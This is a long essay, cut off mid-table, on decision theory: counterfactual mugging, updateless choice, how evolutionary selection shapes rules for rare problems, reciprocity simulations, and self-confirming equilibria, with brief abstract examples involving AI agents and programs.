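An updateless agent has a serious objection to this compromise. A lagging agent can foresee that in a year it will abandon a bargain that looks good to it now, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to keep the bargain. And an updateless agent departs from what is best in its present situation only when its initial beliefs give it a good reason. The essay's answer is that a reason based on initial beliefs is good only if those beliefs were sensible. Suppose designers want an AI to act on human beliefs, but can't tell which of two sets of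 beliefs is the human one. They would want the AI to find out and then act on the right one, but an AI that was updateless about the question would hedge between them forever. People are in a similar position, since they are still working out which initial beliefs they endorse. This answer seems right for beliefs that are merely careless, but it is less convincing for a coin that everyone agrees was fair. The essay doesn't treat Eventual Learning as a strict requirement of rationality.

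The essay also considers treating the heads and tails versions of the agent as parties to a bargain. A simple bargain fails because the tails version only loses money and the heads version can offer her nothing in return. If they bargained over many matters at once, the tails version might agree to pay Omega some of the time. The essay leaves open whether geometric averages are relevant here, but an example shows how they could be. Suppose an agent has savings of $100,000 and no income, and maximises the geometric mean of her final wealth over heads and tails. She would agree to pay for 495 weeks and then stop. Her tails version would keep $50,500 and her heads version would have just over $5 million. The arithmetic is the same as for the shared coin, but applied to outcomes that are merely possible.

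### Paying without a prior commitment

In Nesov's version, the agent cannot commit in advance, because she hears of the arrangement only after the coin has landed. The argument for paying anyway is that choosing well means following the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who responds to what she has seen, but not vice versa, so selecting policies never does worse when judged before the agent has seen anything. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when Omega asks, you have to pay when Omega asks.

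Suppose Omega charges $1 to take part, before the toss. An agent who pays the $1 because the bargain looks good, but refuses to pay the $100 after tails, loses $1 every time and never wins anything, because Omega foresees the refusal. If the game is common, selection eliminates such agents. Whether it then favours agents who pay both amounts over agents who never take part depends on the coin tosses. If each game has its own toss, agents who pay both amounts gain an average of $4,949 a game, while those who stay out get nothing. If a single toss applies to everyone and lands tails, agents who pay both amounts lose $101, so staying out is better.

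*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* objects to paying by asking where the one-half in the calculation comes from, now that the agent knows how the coin landed. DiGiovanni develops this objection at length in *Against dynamic consistency*, mostly using the transparent Newcomb problem. He treats a person before and after new evidence as two decision-makers who share most of their values. If the earlier one can bind the later one, by a contract or by modifying herself, she should. But merely intending that the later one will pay doesn't bind her, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. The policy of paying is best only from the perspective of someone who doesn't know how the coin landed, and the later agent does know.

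DiGiovanni also answers an argument from Parfit's hitchhiker. Joe Carlsmith observed that a traveller in the desert would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay, and wondered why he shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni replies by imagining the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does. She meets the driver in the city, and he demands that she burn $5, though he is frail and harmless. Intuitively, she has no reason to do it, even though she would have been glad for her son to make any arrangement that saved him.

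The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the driver didn't base her forecast on the mother's choice. Even so, DiGiovanni seems right that many people overestimate what their resolutions achieve. Omega rewards agents who *would* pay, so someone who firmly resolves to pay but would keep the money after tails gets nothing after heads, and her fitness is the same as a refuser's. DiGiovanni accepts that it might be sensible to talk oneself into believing in updateless choice beforehand, but objects when people apply it where no earlier self could have made a commitment. In the case of the mathematical digit, there may never have been a time when the agent knew of the offer but not the digit.

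*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes paying as cooperation with one's past self, which is meant to make paying more palatable. The recommendations stay the same, but the motive is presented as separate from decision theory. On this description, someone who refuses to pay would have to reject any obligation to a past self who never asked for anything.

Everyday intuitions don't settle whether such agents would pay. In a commenter's version, a lottery company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you and picks the loser. Most people would probably pay him back, but they would have other reasons to. Another commenter pointed out that you will go on living next door to Bob and want him to do such favours again. The prize in this story also doesn't depend on whether you would have repaid him, as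 it does in a counterfactual mugging.

In a variant that forum writers call the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead after either result, and one who always refuses gets nothing. This seems at first to prove that agents should pay, because the advantage of paying doesn't depend on an outcome that never happened.

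But an agent can treat heads and tails differently. Suppose that Omega plays this game once, using a single coin toss for all the agents, and the coin lands tails. An agent who would pay only after heads keeps her $100 and still collects the $10,000, so she does better than an agent who always pays. Selection then favours agents who refuse after tails but would have paid after heads, because Omega rewards them for what they would have done. If each agent has a separate coin, agents who always pay do better, averaging $9,900 compared with $4,950 for those who pay only after heads.

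## Whether rules shaped by common problems settle the rare ones

Most of the calculations so far have compared agents whose policies differ in one problem and agree in every other, such as one that pays Omega only after heads. Real agents seldom have a separate answer for each situation, because no brain or program can store answers to every situation it might meet. They work out their choices from rules that cover many situations. Selection favours a rule because of how it does in common problems, and the rule's answers to rare problems spread with it.

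The main objection to the argument about rare problems is that selection acted on general rules, which also determine what an agent does in rare cases. Those who raise it accept that no ancestor ever gained anything by leaving $1,000 in a glass box, but argue that an agent facing Newcomb's problem will still treat the boxes as its general rule implies.

A commenter on an online forum gave the example of a spaceship that crosses the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no signal can return. Nothing that happens to the crew afterwards can affect how many descendants anyone outside leaves, yet people outside would still care whether the crew were suffering. Selection favoured concern for relatives and companions, and that concern continues after the crew cross the horizon. The commenter argued that if human preferences extend this far beyond what selection favoured,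 a disposition to cooperate with agents who reason alike might also extend to agents in other universes, although nobody gains descendants by it.

### What the common cases leave open

The example shows that selection in ordinary cases can leave people with definite attitudes to cases that no ancestor faced, but not that selection picked those attitudes. One person might care how other people fare, another only about what she may still hear of them, and a third only about people she can still help. Among people who live within walking distance of one another, all three behave in nearly the same way and leave nearly the same number of descendants. Once the ship has crossed the horizon and its passengers can no longer be heard from or helped, only the first goes on worrying about them. We know from experience that many people resemble her, but we could not have inferred this from their ancestors'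 survival.

Selection does not determine behaviour in a rare problem if agents who would do the opposite would have spread just as well. An agent usually still has a settled disposition, fixed by its wiring, upbringing or training. Someone who knows how the agent works may therefore be able to predict quite well what it would do in front of two full boxes. The argument about rare problems is compatible with this, because it requires only that selection does not determine the choice.

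The objection would be stronger if something, most obviously simplicity, regularly favoured one extension of a rule over the others. If copying errors turn the more complex of two equally successful rules into the simpler one nine times as often as the reverse, drift will leave the simpler rule in place about 90% of the time.

Selection can also remove an exception for glass boxes because, like any elaborate procedure, it takes resources to maintain. If this small burden in every life outweighs the exception's rare gain, the exception disappears from a large population, and behaviour with glass boxes then follows the general rule.

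General rules can also be easier to change. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* uses this advantage to explain why representing the world might benefit a creature at all. It compares creatures that react by reflex with creatures that first sort what they perceive into categories. A reflexive creature may need to tie many different perceptions to one response, while a sorting creature ties the response to the category. If 200 different sights and sounds signal danger and the best response changes from fleeing to freezing, the reflexive creature must alter 200 links and the sorting creature only one.

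So economy favours broad rules with few exceptions, but that doesn't mean it favours any particular decision theory. "Take what is on the table" is a very simple rule, and creatures that follow it take both transparent boxes. A creature that already keeps track of what others expect of it could extend the habit to the predictor with little added complexity, and might leave the small box. If a creature sorts its problems into categories, its choice depends largely on whether it treats two glass boxes as free money, a gift that creates obligations or a test of character, and selection has had no opportunity to correct that classification.

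No one way of extending a rule from common problems to rare ones is better than all the others in every environment. *The roots of rationality* cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of optimising is best in every setting. For every assumption a method relies on, there is an environment in which that assumption misleads. A rule that suits every common problem can therefore do badly in a rare one.

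### Letting rules compete across many games

Standard evolutionary game theory studies which behaviour spreads in a single game. Galeazzi and Franke's *Smart Representations* comes closer to what the objection describes, because whole ways of choosing compete across a wide range of games. Each of these, which they call a choice mechanism, combines a way of representing a decision with a method for choosing an act given that representation. In the earlier version, *Smart Transformations* (2015), agents may represent a decision using their actual payoffs, altruistic or competitive versions of them, or regret, which is the difference between what an act earns and what the best act would have earned against the same move by the partner.

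Suppose the agents are cautious and choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. If they judge outcomes by actual payoffs, they are following the maximin rule. If they judge outcomes by regret, they choose the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Two games show how maximin and regret minimisation differ. In both, a player picks A or B, and B always earns 2. In one game, A earns 10 against a partner who picks A and 1 against a partner who picks B. In the other, these two payoffs are swapped. A maximin player picks B in both games, because A might earn only 1. A regret minimiser picks A in both, because her regret is at most 1 if she picks A but could be 8 if she picks B. If the games are equally common, the regret minimiser averages 5.5, whether her partner always picks A or always picks B, and the maximin player averages 2.

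*Smart Transformations* proves that, across symmetric games with two players and two acts, regret minimisers do better than maximin players, even though selection runs on payoffs and not on regret. It presents the result as independent of how often each game occurs, provided that every possible game has some chance of occurring. That proviso can't be enough, because the result also needs games to occur in a reasonably even mixture. If nearly every encounter were the game in which A earns 10 against A, a lone regret minimiser among maximin players would earn 1 there while the others earned 2. Regret minimisers would then spread only if they already made up more than a ninth of the population.

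With that condition, this is good formal support for the carry-over objection. Selection over many games can favour one general rule over another, and the favoured rule also determines behaviour in games that hardly ever occur.

It also illustrates the reply. A third rule treats the partner's possible moves as equally likely and picks the act with the highest average payoff. In every symmetric game with two acts, this rule and regret minimisation make the same choice, because both favour the act whose payoffs have the higher sum. Selection over such games therefore can't favour one rule over the other, though the two can choose differently when there are three options.

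| Option | If the partner makes one move | If the partner makes the other | Average payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The averaging agent picks X and the regret minimiser picks Y. If a population had met only two-act games, every member would have a definite answer to its first three-act problem, but the most common answer would depend on which of the two equally successful rules had happened to spread.

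### Cooperation with strangers as a test case

Economists have run many experiments in which people play a game once, for real money, with an anonymous partner. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich 2003) describes one such game, in which player A cooperates or defects and player B sees A's move before choosing. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 2. If A cooperates and B defects, B gets 7 and A gets nothing. A self-interested B should defect, and in slightly more general versions of the game, 40 to 60 percent of second movers do give nothing back. But another 40 to 60 percent give back more when they have received more.

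Under CDT and EDT, a self-interested second mover should keep the money. The same is true under FDT unless A's choice depended on a forecast of hers, which is unlikely because the players are anonymous. So repaying doesn't reveal which decision theory a second mover holds. Those who repay either value something besides money or are following a rule they learned elsewhere.

Many biologists and psychologists favour the explanation that people apply to strangers the rules that suited neighbours, because humans evolved in small groups with frequent repeated dealings, where anonymous one-off encounters were rare. This is the carry-over objection applied to humans. If the explanation is right, selection in common problems has fixed behaviour in a rare one, against the agent's own interest there.

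Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated this idea in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. In each generation, 500 agents pair off at random and play a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other b. Some pairs play one round and others play repeatedly, with the average number of rounds set between 2 and 100. Agents don't know which kind of pair they are in and see only a cue, a number that tends to be higher in repeated pairs. Each agent then either plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, or always defects. Agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, with some mutation, for 10,000 generations.

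In one set of runs, the agents formed the most accurate beliefs the cue allowed, and the trait that evolved was how often they cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-off. Delton and colleagues started this rate near zero, the best value under standard theory, but it rarely stayed there. The results below are for runs with a benefit of 3 and half the pairs one-off.

| Average rounds in a repeated pair | Chance that a belief in a one-off encounter is wrong | Expected return on cooperating, per 1 spent | Cooperation that evolved on that belief |
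|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | 1.3 | 87% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 2.9 | 96% |
| 10, with clearer cues | 6.7% | 1.2 | 47% |

The third column follows from a short calculation. Cooperating in the opening round costs c. If the relationship turns out to last n rounds and the partner also opens by cooperating, it secures n − 1 further rounds worth b − c each. So cooperating on the belief that the encounter is one-off pays when

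q × (b − c) × (n − 1) > c

where q is the chance that the belief is wrong. This is frequency times stakes once more, except that the frequency is that of a mistake. Cooperation evolved least where the margin was thin and mistakes were rare.

In the other set of runs, the agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection shaped how much evidence they needed before concluding that a relationship would last. They became very reluctant to conclude that it would not. With the same modest benefits, agents cooperated in about 60% of encounters that were actually one-off and defected in only 1% of those that were repeated. The effect persisted when Delton and colleagues made agents defect by accident 5% of the time and replaced tit-for-tat with a strategy that never forgives. It failed mostly where benefits were so small and relationships so short that reciprocity itself gave no advantage.

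These runs support the objection, but the agents cooperate in one-off encounters because they can't be sure which encounters are one-off. With a benefit of 3 and ten rounds, the advantage vanishes once q falls below about 5.6%. The problems that divide the decision theories usually stipulate certainty, and the agent in Nesov's story knows that she will never see Omega again. If she believes this firmly enough, uncertainty gives her no reason to pay. If she has doubts, she may pay, but so might a CDT agent with the same doubts.

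The mechanism also weakens when one-off encounters are very rare. Delton and colleagues tried one-off shares from 10% to 90%, and think that even 10% is probably ten times too high for ancestral bands. If the true share was 1% and the other values matched the table's second row, an agent that reasons accurately would conclude that an encounter was one-off only about once in 690 encounters, and a third of those conclusions would be wrong. Cooperating on those occasions would raise its lifetime earnings by roughly one part in 4,000. Drift would outweigh an advantage that small in a population of 500, though in a population of 10,000 selection would usually prevail, if not by a wide margin. If one-off encounters were as rare as proponents of the carry-over explanation tend to suppose, selection may hardly have affected how people treated strangers they were sure they would never meet again.

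### How rare were one-off encounters?

Fehr and Henrich reject the carry-over explanation, which they call the maladaptation hypothesis. One of their arguments is that, in the human past, it was not rare to meet people one was unlikely to see again. Where groups are fluid and people migrate, the chance of meeting again varies from person to person, and so do the costs and benefits of helping. Selection should therefore have produced people who can withdraw all cooperation from someone who is passing through.

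If this is right, one-off encounters would not be an example of a rare problem. They would have been frequent enough for selection to act directly on behaviour in them, so the behaviour would be neither a side effect nor a product of drift. Fehr and Henrich conclude that repaying strangers is an adaptive trait that existing theories don't explain, and that biologists need other accounts of how it evolved. Their disagreement with Delton and colleagues is largely a factual one about f, the frequency in the earlier formula, in an environment that nobody can now observe.

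Fehr and Henrich also present evidence that people aren't confused about which situation they are in. In one public goods experiment, where players could punish one another, members of lasting groups contributed 95 percent of their money, while people in one-off groups contributed 60 to 70 percent. In a series of ten ultimatum games, 82 percent of responders immediately demanded more once proposers could see their past behaviour. When five responders competed for one offer, so that a single refusal no longer punished the proposer, the probability of refusing a 20 percent share fell from 0.8 to 0.15. After a set of anonymous one-shot experiments, 96 percent of 120 subjects said they had believed the instructions about anonymity and changing partners.

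This evidence counts against the crude version of the explanation, which says that people can't tell a stranger from a neighbour. It counts less against the 2011 model, whose agents also respond to cues, cooperating nearly always when they expect a long relationship and less often when they don't. The questionnaire is weaker evidence still, because what people say they believe may differ from what guides their behaviour. Delton and colleagues cite experiments in which verbal promises of anonymity had little effect, while a visibly anonymous procedure made people less generous and a picture of eyes made them more generous. Price, reviewing books on the subject, adds that experimental games are nothing like the conditions in which ancestral humans cooperated.

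Fehr and Henrich's comparison with other primates is harder to answer. Many species live in small groups where unrelated animals meet repeatedly, yet researchers have observed nothing close to human reciprocity in them. Zoos often keep primates in much larger groups than they would form in the wild, and the animals don't start cooperating there by mistake. So repeated dealings can't be enough to produce the human rule. Whatever humans carry over to strangers depends on other features of human psychology, which repeated dealings shaped in our species but not in theirs.

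### When defectors can make amends

In the model, an agent that starts by defecting must keep defecting. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, rebuilt the simulation with help from Delton and Krasnow and ran it for all 750 combinations of parameter values. He too found plenty of one-shot cooperation with the original two strategies, and he then changed the strategies.

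Zefferman first replaced the permanent defector with Dimas, an agent that defects in the opening round and cooperates from then on. One-shot cooperation became less common. In another treatment, he used "Hesitant Grim", which defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and keeps cooperating until its partner defects. He also had 5% of the starting population play tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, in place of tit-for-tat. One-shot cooperation then almost disappeared under every combination of parameter values, and agents came to open with defection even when the cue strongly suggested a long relationship.

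Against tit-for-two-tats, Hesitant Grim escapes punishment for its first defection, so it earns more in that round and still enjoys all the later cooperation. Tit-for-tat would have retaliated, but selection doesn't preserve it over tit-for-two-tats where everyone cooperates, because the two behave identically there and earn the same. Retaliation protects first-round cooperation, but nobody in a cooperative population has occasion to retaliate. This is an unreached point of the kind that Selten worried about, and drift there can undo the cooperation that everyone sees.

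Zefferman also worked out the case in which the agents get no cue. He counted how many of 250 combinations of values would lead a population to spend most of its time, in the long run, in the state where agents open with cooperation. The share was 65% against permanent defectors, 42% against Dimas, and zero with Hesitant Grim and tit-for-two-tats.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication*, replied that these results agree with their model. In the treatments where one-shot cooperation vanishes, defecting is the best opening move even for an agent who is certain that the relationship is long. An agent who mistakes a long relationship for a one-off encounter then loses nothing, and their model also predicts no one-shot cooperation in that case. They had set out to explain what uncertainty adds once reciprocity exists, not how reciprocity arose.

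The reply is fair, and it clarifies the scope of the original result. The opening move that works best in long relationships determines how strangers are treated, which is the point of the carry-over objection. But which move works best depends on the available strategies, and a population can gain or lose a strategy such as tit-for-two-tats for reasons unconnected with strangers. In a reply to earlier critics, Delton and colleagues held that selection should generally favour generosity when cooperation brings gains from trade. Zefferman's runs are a reason to doubt that it generally does.

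Zimmermann and Efferson, however, find the model so flexible that selection is well defined only after the modeller restricts the agents' psychology. Under those restrictions, the behaviour that evolves is that of an unbiased rational agent, with no need for a bias carried over from repeated dealings. According to *Super-additive cooperation*, neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports one-shot cooperation by itself when players can choose how much to give instead of giving all or nothing.

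Another explanation is that selection may reward the repayment of trust directly, rather than repayment carrying over from more common problems. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, recommend looking at games in which one player moves first, such as the ultimatum game and the trust game. Apparently irrational responses can evolve there, including repaying trust when no one can enforce it. Selection rewards repayment if the first mover can partly foresee it, as in the example of the stranger with the train fare. The behaviour would still have to carry over from face-to-face encounters to anonymous laboratory terminals.

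Zefferman concludes that selection gave people a readiness to learn and follow local norms. Repeated games have many stable patterns of behaviour, some cooperative and some not, and someone born into a group does best by following its pattern. He illustrates this with a world in which half of all encounters are one-off, repeated ones last two rounds on average, and help gives the recipient eight times what the helper gives up. Isolated groups there would be equally likely to settle on opening with cooperation or on opening like Dimas. Competition between groups might later favour the cooperative ones, which get higher payoffs. In support, he cites experiments across many societies, in which a society's involvement in markets and the potential gains from cooperating in its everyday life predicted generosity much better than the individual players' characteristics did.

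If Zefferman is right, people facing a problem that is new to their society would apply whichever local norm seemed closest. Members of two equally successful societies could then treat the same pair of glass boxes differently, one as a bargain to honour and the other as money to take.

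## Whether experience can correct beliefs about actions not taken

If predictors became common, two societies that treat the same pair of glass boxes differently could compare their earnings, but that might not end their disagreement. CDT, EDT and FDT also disagree about what an agent would have received if she had chosen differently, which nobody ever observes.

### What an agent sees after acting

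In a 2010 passage that Oesterheld quotes in his paper on cooperation across the multiverse, Yudkowsky argued that we cannot test EDT, CDT or his own timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, by trying actions and checking each theory's forecasts of their consequences. He called all three theories "eternally unfalsifiable". They make the same predictions about what follows the action the agent performs, but differ about the actions she does not perform. If her choice is the output of a deterministic computation, those other actions were never even logically possible.

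Suppose an agent cooperates with an exact copy of herself and each receives $1,000,000. She may take this as a success for EDT or FDT, since she thinks that defecting would have left her with $1,000. A causal theorist replies that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have brought her $1,001,000. Playing again doesn't settle the disagreement. If she defects next time and receives $1,000, the causal theorist says that the copy happened to defect in that round, and that cooperating would have left her with nothing.

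*Can you control the past?* describes the dispute between CDT and EDT as a disagreement about which kind of "if" to use when asking what to expect if one does something. A record of past outcomes, such as a bank statement, lists only what happened, so one can't tell from it which "if" is right.

Yudkowsky's claim needs a qualification, because the value CDT gives to an action can differ from what the action brings on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two scenarios in which CDT agents voluntarily lose money. In the one that involves a single choice, a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one box or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already fixed and at least one box is full, so at least one box has a 50% or better chance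 of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it and expects a profit of at least 50 cents. In fact, the box he chooses is full only 25% of the time, so he loses 25 cents per purchase on average.

A defender of CDT can answer that the 50 cents was not a forecast. Once the buyer settles on a box, he has evidence that it is empty, so CDT advises him to switch to the other, and then the same thing happens again. If he opens both boxes, he finds $3 in the one he left at least three times out of four. On the causal theorist's account, he was right to buy a box but keeps buying the wrong one. Both sides therefore expect buyers to lose money, but they disagree about whether buying is a mistake. An onlooker may reasonably find the causal theorist's position uncomfortable, but the contents of the boxes do not contradict it.

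### Repeating what has worked

An agent could ignore the theories and repeat whichever action has had the best results. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent who learns in this way ends up following EDT. The proof, which he admits is trivial, is that the average payoff after past instances of an action estimates E(U | act = a), the quantity EDT maximises. In Newcomb's problem, the averages would be about $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

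This doesn't mean that experience favours EDT, because the learner assumed from the outset that an action is worth whatever has usually accompanied it. People who have just left hospital are in worse health, on average, than people who haven't been there, but that isn't a reason to avoid hospitals. A CDT agent reads the Newcomb record in the same way, as a comparison between people whose boxes were full and people whose boxes were empty.

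Two learners with accurate records can also learn different lessons if they sort those records differently. In the transparent version, a learner who keeps a separate average for each situation it sees will find that, with both boxes full, taking both has brought $1,001,000 and leaving the small one has brought $1,000,000. It learns to take both, and once the predictor anticipates this it earns about $11,000 a round. A learner who instead follows each policy for a month and compares the results would find that leaving the small box earns $990,010 a round and taking both earns $11,000, so it would learn to leave the small box.

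### Beliefs about a link between two choices

EDT and FDT agents also need to know how strongly their choices are linked to those of others. In a donation game where a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3, cooperation is worthwhile if the strength of this link, r, exceeds one third. For exact copies, r is clearly 1. For agents who are only somewhat alike, it is hard to say what would make one estimate of r correct.

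One argument for this worry comes from online discussions of cooperation between distant agents. Alice and Bob are programs about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code, but they are about equally complex, so neither can run the other to see what it does. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar structure, or came out of the same training method, and concludes that they will probably choose alike. Her estimate of how their choices are linked is a belief about what Bob's program would return if hers returned "cooperate" and what it would return if hers returned "defect", but only one of those conditions will come true.

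The belief about the other condition is odd because the output of Alice's program is mathematically fixed, like a digit of pi, although she doesn't yet know what it is. We can calculate what would have happened if a quantum coin had landed the other way by putting that result into the equations of physics. But we can't calculate whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of pi were 9, because it is not 9 and any calculation would have to rely on the same mathematics that the question asks us to change.

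Alice can rely on hunches that have served her well, as mathematicians do when they guess which conjectures are worth pursuing. She can correct these hunches whenever someone proves or refutes a statement they bear on. So Alice and Bob may come to agree about every mathematical fact that anyone can check, yet still have different hunches about unrealised conditions.

Suppose two observers both give Alice a 99% chance of defecting, and Bob a 1% chance of cooperating if she defects. They differ only about what Bob will do if Alice cooperates. The first observer gives him a 90% chance of cooperating, and the second gives him 10%. Their overall forecasts of Bob's cooperation are then 1.89% and 1.09%, and it would take many games to tell these forecasts apart. Yet by the first observer's figures, cooperating is worth 3 × (0.90 − 0.01) − 1 = 1.67 more to Alice than defecting, and by the second's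 it is worth 0.73 less.

Experience corrects excessive optimism much more readily than excessive pessimism. If Alice follows EDT and shares the second observer's view, she defects and never learns how Bob would have responded to cooperation. If she instead shares the first observer's view, she cooperates and soon discovers whether she was too optimistic.

The same thing can happen with promises. Alice considers publicly committing to a cooperative arrangement but has a hunch that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't. Bob would have responded in kind, and had a hunch that he would, but he sees only that Alice made no commitment. In another case, Alice has already promised to cooperate with anyone who performs a certain manoeuvre, a promise she chose because it seemed easy to understand. Bob reads her code and suspects that performing the manoeuvre would make her defect, so he doesn't perform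 it. In both cases they lose the gains from cooperation, and neither ever sees a prediction turn out wrong.

New evidence can change how strongly an agent thinks her choice is linked to someone else's. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines Alice learning whether Wikipedia describes Bob as a former lumberjack. If Alice thinks the strength of the link, r, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, her estimate averages 0.3, so she defects. If she learned which it was, she would cooperate in the second case and gain 0.8, so the information is worth 0.4 to her in advance. But Bob's past as a lumberjack affects her estimate of r only through her hunches about what lumberjacks have in common with her.

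### Wrong beliefs that last

Game theorists have studied a closely related problem. In a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993), each player does what is best given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but may be wrong about points that play never reaches. The players can repeat the game indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs. A player may therefore miss a change of strategy that would benefit him, which cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium.

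Suppose Ann could ask a neighbour for help. Asking lowers her payoff by 1, and getting help raises it by 3. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he always helps and an 80% chance that he never does. Asking once has an expected value of 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so if she expects only one chance to ask, she doesn't. If he would have helped, she doesn't find out, and her mistake lasts as long as she lives beside him.

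She has more reason to experiment if she expects further occasions. Should he help the first time, she gains 2 on each later one, so with n occasions in all, asking is worthwhile when

0.2 × 2 × (n − 1) > 0.4,

which means when n is greater than 2. If her initial estimate is 5% instead of 20%, she needs ten occasions. Wrong beliefs about untried actions are therefore safest from correction in problems that an agent expects to meet only once or twice, and many of the problems that divide the decision theories are of this sort.

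In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) narrow the possible beliefs by letting players use what they know about one another's payoffs. Ann might reason that helping would be no trouble for her neighbour and that he would enjoy the company. Such reasoning can correct some mistakes without any experiment, but she must know what he wants and trust him to act on it.

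In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call such false beliefs "superstitions" and find them in economic policy too. The Lucas critique is that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold after the government changes the policy. A government can be wrong for a long time about a policy it has never tried.

Selection is no better than learning at correcting false beliefs about actions not taken. A superstition that never changes what anyone does has no effect on payoffs, so it can drift, as behaviour does at unreached points in a game. A superstition that discourages a profitable action lowers payoffs, but selection can act on it only if some agents lack it and try the action.

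Ann's superstition about her neighbour is false, and she could discover this with a single request. In the dispute over decision theory, by contrast, an agent who has cooperated with her copy cannot discover by any request or experiment what defecting *on that occasion* would have brought. Alice and Bob's case falls between these two. Alice could discover how Bob reacts to her commitment by making it, but her hunches lead her not to.

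### Forcing an agent to experiment

The standard remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose an option at random, even if it looks bad. If Alice occasionally makes the commitment, she finds that Bob reciprocates, and they can continue cooperating. Random choices can also do harm, since many of the options that look bad are bad, and a single random defection may end cooperation that was working well.

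The results of forced experiments also depend on how the experiments are randomised. Suppose two exact copies play a donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 3. Both normally defect, but each cooperates at random in 1% of rounds, using its own private die. When one copy experiments, the other almost always defects. Cooperating therefore averages 3 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.97 and defecting averages 0.03, so both copies conclude that they should defect. If they shared one die, they would always experiment in the same rounds. Cooperating would then earn them 2 each and defecting nothing, so both would learn to cooperate.

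When an agent chooses by rolling a private die, her action is independent of everything that normally produces it. Doctors randomise drug trials for the same reason, and the result measures what an action causes, which is what a CDT agent wants to know. An EDT or FDT agent wants to know what tends to happen when her own reasoning leads her to cooperate, and she can't learn this from actions chosen by a die. So random exploration works well when Bob sees Alice's commitment and reacts to it, but poorly when the two choose at the same moment and only their similarity connects them.

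Alice and Bob could try talking instead. Alice might announce that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut". She sees this as clear evidence of what she will do, but Bob sees a new fact about what her program prints, and he has to use his own hunches to decide what it implies about her later move. They could also agree to cooperate only when each can prove that the other will, which works between certain simple programs. But before either program rewrites itself this way, it must again use its hunches to judge whether the change would turn out well.

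A more promising idea is for Alice and Bob to pool their hunches, apply both sets to many mathematical questions with checkable answers, and keep the set that makes fewer errors. This assumes that hunches which do well on checkable questions also do well on the rest. That is reasonable, and people often rely on similar assumptions, but no one can test it on the questions whose answers can't be checked. The agents may also be unable to develop a good hunch without studying so much that they learn the answer they were trying to stay uncertain about. Once Alice knows what Bob will do, her choice is no longer evidence about it.

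It is unclear how weak the pressure on these hunches is. Alice doesn't know in advance which conditions will come true, so she applies the same hunches to all of them. Some do come true, and she corrects her hunches based on what happens. Agents also lose when they meet and can't cooperate, and selection would act on these losses if such meetings were frequent.

Even then, selection might bring about agreement without favouring any particular view. For example, there might be two equally good sets of hunches, where agents who share a set cooperate and earn 2 each, while mixed pairs fail to cooperate and earn nothing. If a share x of the population has the first set, its holders average 2x and the others average 2(1 − x). The first set therefore spreads if x starts above one half and dies out if x starts below, so the population ends up agreeing on whichever set was more common at the start.

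### Whether winnings are a neutral score

Observation doesn't distinguish between the theories, so many people prefer to compare how much each theory's followers earn. Philosophers know this old argument as a taunt to causal decision theorists, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Schwarz denied that average earnings are the right test.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) recounts a version of Newcomb's problem, by the philosopher James Joyce, that makes the causal theorist's side more intuitive. On Monday a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he deposited a million dollars in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. Whatever is in the account has been there since Friday, so refusing the bill on Monday seems a strange way to increase it.

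Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that they chose wisely. They also described a transparent version of the problem, in which EDT agents, like CDT agents, usually end up poor. An EDT agent who cites one-boxers' wealth as evidence of wisdom must therefore accept that an FDT agent can use the same argument against her.

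Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, separates doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Heirs are richer than other people, but not because they choose better. The causal theorist says that one-boxers are like heirs, since the million is already in the box when they arrive. Wells thinks this answers the old "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, and offers a new case in which the same kind of argument succeeds against EDT.

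The result can also depend on which people one counts. The table shows this for the transparent boxes and for XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, one house in a hundred has termites, and the letter goes only to payers with clean houses and refusers with termites.

| Problem | Counting everyone | Counting only those in the position described |
|---|---|---|
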